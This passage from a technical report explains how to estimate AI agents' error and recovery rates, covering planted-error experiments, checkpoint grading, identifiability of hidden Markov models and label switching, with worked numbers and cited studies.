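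Recovery also became less likely with time. Claude Opus 4.8 recovered from 29% of its errors when it took over immediately and from 18% when it took over 20 steps later. Old errors may be harder to correct, or more of the runs may already be impossible to recover. Asking a person to attempt the repair from the same starting points would help distinguish these explanations.

No model recovered in any of the 180 attempts at 25 steps. By then, the screenshot of the error had dropped out of the agent's context, which held only the latest 20 screenshots. Hu and colleagues attribute this collapse largely to the lost evidence. But their percentages imply that only five of the 247 attempts at 20 steps succeeded, so the drop to zero could partly be chance.

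Bang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Recovery*, used artificial errors instead. They replayed successful agent runs up to an intermediate step, then used a separate policy to introduce errors. This reverses the selection, because the errors occur only on tasks that the agent can already solve.

Their definition of recovery is also stricter than the chain's. The agent must restore the earlier state closely enough that replaying the rest of the original actions completes the task. An agent that repaired the damage another way would be back in the clean state but would fail the test, so the results probably underestimate r.

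The instructions that accompany a planted error also affect the result. Agents rarely restored the earlier state without being asked, and an explicit request raised the rate by an average of 17.86 percentage points. In the study by Hu and colleagues, agents recovered from 102 of the 2,250 starting points without hints, 145 when told that an error had occurred, and 226 when told where it was. An evaluator who wants to measure an agent's ordinary recovery rate should not reveal that anything is wrong.

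An agent's history can affect its success even when its environment is unchanged. In *The Cost of Failure*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) inserted one to three invalid actions and their error messages into the histories of agents doing simulated household tasks. The insertions didn't change the environment or the number of actions remaining, but they lowered success by 1.9 to 3.8 percentage points more than neutral text of the same length did. A planted error therefore lacks part of the difficulty of a natural one if the agent's history doesn't include the actions that caused it.

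One way to keep the history natural is to mislead the agent and let it make the mistake itself. Xiao and colleagues, for example, showed the agent an observation from two actions earlier without changing the environment. The evaluator still has to check that an error occurred, because some agents will act correctly despite the outdated observation.

The Cost of Failure experiment also casts doubt on the chain's assumption that a repaired run is as reliable as one that has had no errors. If failed actions remain in the agent's context, the error rate may be higher after a recovery than at the start. In *SecondChance*, the test program had already corrected the error in 180 runs, and the agent undid the correction at least once in 20 of them. The chain counts each of these reversals as a new error, so an evaluator should compare the error rate after a recovery with the rate before any error.

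### Grading the same run at several checkpoints

A grader that can assess unfinished work can grade one run at several points. Survival grades are not useful for this, because every grade after a failure is also a fail. The sequence of grades therefore shows only when the run failed, and the survival curve already gives the distribution of failure times.

Clean-finish grades are more informative because a fail followed by a pass is direct evidence of recovery. In the worked chain, 6.4% of runs fail at step 10 and pass at step 20. The mixture of easy and hard tasks that imitated that chain's clean-finish curve would never produce this sequence under a strict grader, because its agent never corrects an error.

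Researchers who model student learning have debated the difference between average curves and sequences. In Bayesian knowledge tracing, a student either knows a skill or does not, and may learn it at each practice opportunity. The model has four parameters: the chance of knowing the skill at the start, the chance of learning it at each opportunity, the chance of a slip (a wrong answer despite knowing the skill), and the chance of a correct guess.

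Beck and Chang (2007), in *Identifiability*, gave three sets of parameters that produce practically the same curve of correct answers against practice. All three have a 10% chance of learning and a 5% chance of a slip. *Properties of the Bayesian Knowledge Tracing* explains that the average curve is an exponential with only three parameters, so it cannot determine the model's four. Beck and Chang concluded that the analyst needed prior beliefs even with large amounts of performance data.

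Doroudi and Brunskill (2017), in *The Misidentified Identifiability Problem of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing*, replied that this was not an identifiability problem. They used an existing result on hidden Markov models to show that, under mild conditions, the model is identifiable from the full sequence of each student's answers, which contains more information than the average at each opportunity. Calculating the chance of a correct second answer from Beck and Chang's parameters shows the difference.

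| Starts with the skill | Correct guess | Second answer correct after a correct first answer | Second answer correct after a wrong first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56% | 0% | 95% | 15% |
| 36% | 30% | 74% | 39% |
| 1% | 53% | 58% | 57% |

In every row, about 53% of first answers and 57% to 58% of second answers are correct, so the averages cannot distinguish the three sets of parameters, but pairs of answers from the same students easily can.

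The same approach can identify an agent's unknown lenient-pass probability, g. Three agents with g of 0, 0.5 and 0.9 had the same success curve but error rates of 0.015, 0.03 and 0.15. Among runs that fail a check after one step, the share that pass after two steps is r + (1 − r − b) × g. This share is 21.5%, 60% and 91% for the three agents. Together with the success curve, it determines g and all three rates.

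The calculation assumes that the grader misses errors independently at each checkpoint. But a fixed set of tests will often either always miss a given error or always catch it. If g were 0.5 and the grader behaved this way, only 25% of the runs that failed after one step would pass after two. The evaluator would then estimate g at about 0.05 and the error rate at 0.016, roughly half its true value. Carefully reviewing some of the graded checkpoints would expose this problem.

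Checkpoints also need suitable tests. An unfinished program can fail the final tests even when the agent is on track, so the evaluator must decide what a clean run should have achieved by each checkpoint. The agent must not see the grades, because they could alert it to errors it would otherwise miss.

Identifiable parameters can still be hard to estimate. Beck and Chang fitted the model separately to each of 3,532 words, using data from 360 children using a computer reading tutor. Adding informative priors reduced the estimated number of encounters a child would need to master the word "Rome" from 5,306 to 16. The priors made the result more plausible but improved predictions on new data only slightly.

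### Spending a limited budget

For most evaluators, it is best to start by labeling every step of a few dozen randomly chosen transcripts. This usually requires no new runs, provides all three rates, and can expose a mistake in the chain itself. The table lists the options in order of preference.

| Option | What it determines | Main cost | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Label every step of 20 to 50 runs | q, r and b, separately for each type of error if reviewers record it | Reviewers' time | Reviewers can recognise an error without hindsight |
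| 2. Record when each error starts, when it ends and how | Recovery probability and r + b, and q if the number of clean steps is known | Less time per run | Reviewers find the errors that matter |
| 3. Grade the same runs at several checkpoints | q, r and b, and g if the grader's mistakes are independent | Tests for unfinished work | The tests measure whether the run is on track |
| 4. Start runs from errors | q, r and b under survival scoring, or r and the unordered pair of q and b under clean-finish scoring | Saved environments and new runs | Planted errors resemble natural ones |
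| 5. Collect more final results | q, r and b under clean-finish scoring only | Very many runs | The three-state chain is right and tasks are equally difficult |

Planted errors should get higher priority when natural ones are rare. The low-error agent spends an average of only 1.2 steps of a 100-step run in the error state, so reviewers would need about 250 runs to observe 300 such steps, compared with 42 for the error-prone agent. It would then make sense to label a small random sample, note which types of error occur, and replay those errors many times. The replays should include both errors that the agent originally corrected and fatal ones.

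## Fitting hidden states and handling label switching

Labelling every step by hand gives all three rates, but reviewers can't read thousands of transcripts. The harness usually records signals that are related to the state, such as whether a command returned an error message. These signals are unreliable, because an agent that is on track sometimes gets an error message and one that has misread its instructions may get none. A hidden Markov model can still estimate the rates from these signals. It combines a Markov chain for the hidden states with a probability for each signal in each state, and assumes that the signal at a step depends only on the state at that step.

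Suppose for now that an agent never breaks down, and that it has an error rate q of 0.03 and a recovery rate r of 0.25. A step produces an error message with probability 10% in the clean state and 60% in the error state. In the long run the agent is in error on 0.03/0.28 = 10.7% of steps, so messages appear on 15.4% of steps. That one percentage can't determine two rates and two message probabilities, but the order of the messages adds information, because errors last for several steps and so messages tend to cluster.

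### Rates from three consecutive signals

Gassiat, Cleynen and Robin (2013), in *Finite state space non parametric Hidden Markov Models are in general identifiable*, prove that patterns of three consecutive signals contain enough information. Their theorem applies to a chain that has a known number of states and has settled into its long-run distribution. It has two conditions:

- The transition matrix has full rank, meaning that no row is a weighted sum of the other rows.
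- The signal distributions are linearly independent, meaning that no state's signal probabilities are a weighted sum of those of the other states.

The probabilities of all patterns of three signals then determine the transition probabilities and the signal probabilities, apart from the names of the states. The proof uses the fact that the first and third signals are independent given the middle state. The table of three-signal probabilities is therefore a sum of products of three factors, with one product for each possible middle state. Under the two conditions, only one such sum fits the table, although its products can come in any order.

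With two states and a yes-or-no signal, we can do the calculation by hand. The example agent produces these frequencies:

| Pattern | Frequency |
|---|---|
| Message at a given step | 0.15357 |
| Messages at two consecutive steps | 0.04080 |
| Messages at the first and third of three steps | 0.03598 |
| Messages at all three steps | 0.01569 |

1. If the steps were independent, messages would appear at any two given steps with probability 0.15357² = 0.02358. The excess is 0.01722 for neighbouring steps and 0.01240 for steps two apart. It shrinks by a factor of 0.72 per step, and this factor is 1 − q − r, so q + r = 0.28.
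2. Let d be the message probability in the error state minus that in the clean state. Dividing 0.01722 by 0.72 gives 0.0239, which equals d² × clean share × error share.
3. The excess for all three steps is 0.01569 − 0.15357 × (2 × 0.04080 + 0.03598) + 2 × 0.15357³, or about 0.00487. Dividing it by 0.01240 gives 0.393, which equals d × (clean share − error share).
4. The two shares add up to 1, so d² = 0.393² + 4 × 0.0239 = 0.25, and d is either 0.5 or −0.5.

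If d is 0.5, the agent is clean on 89.3% of steps, which gives q = 0.03, r = 0.25 and message probabilities of 10% and 60%. If d is −0.5, the same calculation gives q = 0.25, r = 0.03 and message probabilities of 60% and 10%, which is the same model with its state names swapped.

Every run of the three-state chain eventually ends in the failed state, but the proof still works for three-step windows taken partway through many runs, when all three states are possible. The worked chain's transition matrix has full rank, since its determinant is 0.6715. However, if a signal has only two outcomes, its distributions in the three states cannot be linearly independent. With message probabilities of 10%, 35% and 60%, for instance, the middle distribution is the average of the other two. A crash that the evaluator can see would add a third outcome and make the distributions linearly independent.

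Alexandrovich, Holzmann and Leister (2014), in *Nonparametric identification and maximum likelihood estimation for hidden Markov models*, weaken the requirement on the signal distributions, which need only differ from each other. Seven consecutive signals are then enough to identify three states. But their theorem requires a chain that can get from any state to any other, so it does not cover a permanent failed state.

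### When the states become hard to tell apart

For two states, the transition matrix loses full rank exactly when q + r = 1. The chance of being in error at the next step is then the same from both states, so messages no longer cluster. An agent with q = 0.1, r = 0.9 and message probabilities of 10% and 60% produces a message with probability 15% at each step, independently of the other steps. An agent with q = r = 0.5 and message probabilities of 5% and 25% does the same, so no amount of data would distinguish the two. The signals fail the other condition if both states have the same message probability. If it is 15% in each, any q and r fit equally well.

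Estimates become imprecise well before either condition fails completely. Abraham, Gassiat and Naulet (2021), in *Fundamental limits for learning hidden Markov model parameters*, prove how much data a two-state model needs. Suppose that q and r are at least δ, that 1 − q − r has a size of at least ε, and that the signal distributions are at least a distance ζ apart. The number of steps must then be large compared with

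1/(δ²ε⁴ζ⁶).

Halving δ multiplies the required number by 4, halving ε multiplies it by 16, and halving ζ multiplies it by 64. This is a worst-case result, so a particular agent may need less data, but no estimation method can avoid this scaling for all agents.

Overlapping signals will probably be the main problem in practice. In the example, where the message probabilities are 10% and 60%, about 230 steps are enough for the excess at neighbouring steps to be twice its standard error. If the probabilities were 10% and 15%, the same test would take about 1.2 million steps. Even then, the evaluator would only know that messages cluster, and would need more data to estimate the rates.

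In *The Statistical Geometry of Latent Recovery in Hidden Markov Models* (November 2026), Pham, Le and colleagues examine signals that are numerical scores, normally distributed within each state. In one simulation, they fitted a two-state model to sequences of six scores and counted a fit as successful if both fitted averages were close to the true ones. When the true averages were 1.5 standard deviations apart, all 16 fits succeeded with 128 sequences. When they were half a standard deviation apart, only 2 of 16 succeeded with that many, and it took 8,192 sequences for all 16 to succeed.

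They also show that the number of runs needed depends on both the number of similar states and the smallest gap between them. According to their bounds, when the gap between two similar states is halved, estimating the flow between states equally well takes 64 times as many runs. With three similar states, it takes 1,024 times as many. An evaluator who wants to separate several kinds of error with similar signals should therefore look for a better signal before collecting more runs.

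### Why two fits can disagree

Most software fits hidden Markov models with the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm, also called Baum–Welch for these models. It uses the current rate estimates to calculate how likely each state is at each step, re-estimates the rates from those probabilities, and repeats. Two fits to the same data can produce different rates for three reasons, and each calls for a different response.

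| Reason | Likelihoods | Do the rates match after renaming the states? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renamed states | Equal | Yes | Use the same names in both |
| Different models with the same data | Equal | No | Collect another kind of data |
| Local optimum | Different | No | Keep the better fit and try more starting points |

Different models are easy to mistake for the same model with its states renamed. Swapping q and b leaves the survival curve unchanged but changes the recovery probability, so it is not a renaming. Reordering the phases in a Coxian chain is not a renaming either.

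Another such pair is the error-prone agent and the mixed-error agent, which corrects its minor errors but never its serious ones. If both kinds of error produce the same signals, the two agents have the same distributions of signal sequences and final results. Even perfect labels of "clean", "error" and "failed" would not distinguish them. The evaluator would need a signal that differs between minor and serious errors.

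A local optimum is a set of rates that no small change improves, although a better set exists elsewhere. Pham and colleagues ran Baum–Welch from four starting points and kept the fit with the highest likelihood. A least-squares fit can also have several local optima. For that fit, De Castro, Gassiat and Lacour (2015), in *Minimax adaptive estimation of nonparametric hidden Markov models*, recommend starting the search from rough estimates. They calculate these directly from the frequencies of three consecutive signals, much like the calculation by hand above.

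More starting points don't always help. Earlier experiments found that EM behaved badly for some parameter values, which Abraham and colleagues attribute mainly to a lack of information in the data. If many starts give very different rates with nearly equal likelihoods, the states are probably too similar to separate.

### How label switching distorts results

Label switching is harmless within a single fit, but it causes errors when an evaluator combines or compares several fits. The example has two mirror-image solutions, (q, r) = (0.03, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.03). Averaging them gives 0.14 for both rates and a message probability of 35% in both states. Under the averaged model, the agent is in error half the time and gets messages on 35% of steps, but the true figures are 10.7% and 15.4%.

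Bayesian software draws thousands of samples from the posterior, and a trace plots each rate against the sample number. With label switching, the trace for q stays near 0.03, jumps to 0.25 and later jumps back, while the trace for r does the opposite. The sum q + r stays near 0.28 because swapping the names doesn't affect it. If the sampler never jumps, its trace looks normal, but a second run may settle on the other naming, so it is worth running the sampler several times from different starting points.

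Label switching can make bootstrap intervals far too wide. To calculate an interval, the evaluator resamples the runs many times and refits the model each time. If the standard errors are 0.005 for q and 0.03 for r, the 95% interval for q should run from 0.02 to 0.04. If 30% of the refits swap the names of the two hidden states, the interval runs from 0.02 to 0.29.

Comparisons between agents can go wrong in the same way. Two identical agents could appear to have error rates of 0.03 and 0.25, an eightfold difference. If the agents were two versions of the same product, the developer might withdraw a harmless update.

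### Remedies for label switching

The best remedy is to build known facts about the runs into the model. If every run starts clean, the evaluator can set the starting state to clean. The mirror-image solution would then fit the data poorly, because it would start every run in the state with a 60% message probability, while only 10% of first steps produce a message. In the three-state chain, runs never leave the failed state and can reach it only from the error state. Setting the probabilities of the impossible transitions to zero leaves only one of the six possible ways to label the states.

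These constraints don't distort the estimates if the facts behind them are right. An agent that can fail directly from the clean state would violate the second one. Fixing the starting state works only with many runs. A single session that opens with a long stretch of steps without messages favours the right naming by a factor of only about six, because the mirror-image model can also fit those signals with an early change of state.

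If the starting state is uncertain, the evaluator can order the states by a signal, for example by defining the clean state as the one with fewer error messages. This is equivalent to choosing d = 0.5 in the calculation above. Abraham and colleagues use a mathematical version of the same rule. The rule is simple and gives the states a plausible meaning, but it works well only if the signal clearly separates them.

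An ordering rule can distort the estimates when the chosen signal appears at similar rates in both states. Suppose that other signals separate the states well, so that the fitted rates are always close to the true values, q = 0.03 and r = 0.25. The evaluator orders the states by a signal that appears on 18% of clean steps and 22% of error steps, and estimates each percentage with a standard error of four points. In 24% of data sets, the two estimates come out in the wrong order and the rule swaps q and r. The average estimate of q is then 0.76 × 0.03 + 0.24 × 0.25 = 0.083, almost three times the true value.

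The rule also exaggerates the difference between the states. The average gap between the ordered percentages is 5.6 points, while the true gap is 4, and it would be 4.5 points even if the true percentages were equal. The evaluator should therefore order the states by the signal that separates them best, and use no ordering rule if every signal overlaps heavily between the states.

A few hand-labelled steps can also show which fitted state is "clean" and which is "error". Reviewers only need to read some steps that the model confidently assigns to one state. If those assignments are right 95% of the time, the majority of three labels names the states correctly 99% of the time. Labelling takes some work, but it also tests whether the fitted states correspond to clean and error at all. If reviewers find errors equally often in both states, the model may have separated easy tasks from hard ones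 instead.

Relabelling algorithms are most useful when there are thousands of samples to align. In the best-known one, which Stephens published in 2000, each sample has a probability for every state at every step. The algorithm renames the states within each sample to bring these probabilities as close as possible to their average over all samples, recalculates the average, and repeats until the names stop changing. If the average probability of state 1 at step 12 is 90% and one sample has 8%, swapping the two state names in that sample changes its probability to 92%. Some later algorithms compare each sample with a single reference sample instead, which is faster.

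Relabelling makes the state names consistent but doesn't show which state is clean, so the evaluator still needs an informative signal or a few labels. Relabelling can also make overlapping states look better separated than they are.

Whichever remedy evaluators choose, they must rename all of a state's parameters together. Swapping the message probabilities in the example but not q and r would create a different model, which predicts messages on 55% of steps. Pham and colleagues likewise apply one renaming to all the probabilities they compare, because separate renamings could hide real differences in how the states change.

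### Fitting too many states

Renaming cannot help if the model has more states than the agent. In the two-state example, suppose the evaluator fits two error states, A and B, each with a 60% message probability, and gets this transition matrix:

| From | To clean | To error A | To error B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.97 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| Error A | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Error B | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

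Whenever this model is in error, it is equally likely to be in A or B, whatever signals came before. The chance of recovery at the next step is therefore always 25%, and the signals have exactly the same distribution as those of the original agent with one error state. We therefore can't conclude from the signals that the agent corrects one kind of error half the time at each step and never directly corrects the other. Pham and colleagues give a general recipe for splitting a state into several with the same signal distribution. The transition probabilities of the new states can then vary continuously without any change in the data.

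They also measured the effect in a simulation by generating sequences of six scores from a three-state model, then fitting models with three, four and five states. The table gives the average error in the worst row of the transition matrix, after combining destination states that correspond to the same true state, and the average error in the flows between whole groups of states. Both errors are sums of absolute differences between fitted and true probabilities.

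| Fitted states | Worst row, 128 sequences | Worst row, 2,048 sequences | Group flows, 128 sequences | Group flows, 2,048 sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (correct) | 0.139 | 0.031 | 0.196 | 0.047 |
| 4 | 0.441 | 0.319 | 0.255 | 0.061 |
| 5 | 0.663 | 0.421 | 0.290 | 0.074 |

Using 16 times as much data reduced the worst-row error by more than three-quarters when the model had the right number of states, but by little more than a quarter when it had one too many. An error of 0.319 means that about 16 percentage points of probability went to the wrong destination. Estimates of the group flows improved with more data in every case.

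An evaluator who isn't sure how many kinds of error there are should therefore combine fitted states with similar signals and report the totals for each group. The combined states may not form a Markov chain, so multiplying group rates may give the wrong probability for a longer sequence, such as two steps in error followed by recovery. The evaluator can compute that probability directly from the full fitted model.

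Repeated signals can also make extra states appear necessary. If an agent retries the same failing command, one error message makes another more likely even though the state hasn't changed. A hidden Markov model doesn't allow for this dependence, so it may fit better with an extra error state that doesn't correspond to another kind of error. Pham and colleagues suggest checking whether the same states reappear in bootstrap samples and from different starting points. If states keep merging and splitting while the fit stays as good, the evaluator should not interpret them separately.

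### Hidden states in language-model sessions

In *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs*, Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) fitted hidden Markov models to long conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Each LLM answered reading-comprehension questions in one conversation and programming problems in another, with all its earlier answers still in context. The signal was whether each answer was correct, and the chance of a correct answer depended on the hidden state.

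To choose the number of states, they fitted each model to the first 70% of a session and calculated the probability it gave to the remaining results. One state was best for Claude's programming session and GPT-5.2's reading session. They chose three states for the other two sessions, but the evidence was weak. The three-state model gave the later results only 1.24 times the probability that the one-state model did for Claude's reading session, and 1.31 times for GPT-5.2's programming session. They caution against reading three as the true number of states.

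In Claude's reading session, the success rates in the three states were 95%, 66% and 16%. The estimated transition probabilities imply that the states last for 45, 21 and 16 questions on average. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues interpret the states by whether they differ in success and whether they persist. They describe the states as statistical constructs, not internal states of the LLM, and say that a precise interpretation isn't currently feasible.

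The state with 16% success is not like the error state in the three-state chain, because each question is a separate task and leaving the state doesn't mean that the LLM corrected an earlier answer. A run of difficult questions could also produce such a state.

The hidden Markov model gave wider intervals for reliability than a model that treats answers as independent. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues conclude that ignoring dependence may lead to overconfidence, but their checks suggest that much of the extra width comes from fitting additional states. When they shuffled the order of Claude's reading results, which removes most dependence between neighbouring answers, the interval widened slightly, from 21.8 to 22.8 percentage points. On simulated answers that were independent, the three-state model's interval was more than five times as wide as the independent model's.

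Label switching could also affect the published state estimates. The model starts in each state with equal probability and gives the success rates in all states the same prior. If the prior for the transitions is symmetric too, swapping the state labels doesn't change the posterior. Label switching doesn't affect the estimated reliability, which sums over all the states, but the average for a particular state may combine values from different states.

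The published figures are a reason to check for label switching, because the transition matrix and success rates together imply that Claude would answer 69% of questions correctly in the long run, while its estimated reliability was 89%, both in the original order and after shuffling. Averaging over samples in which the states are labeled differently could explain the gap, but so could a session that happened to stay mostly in the best state. Since the three success rates are far apart, anyone who reuses the model could order the states by success rate in each sample before averaging the transition probabilities.
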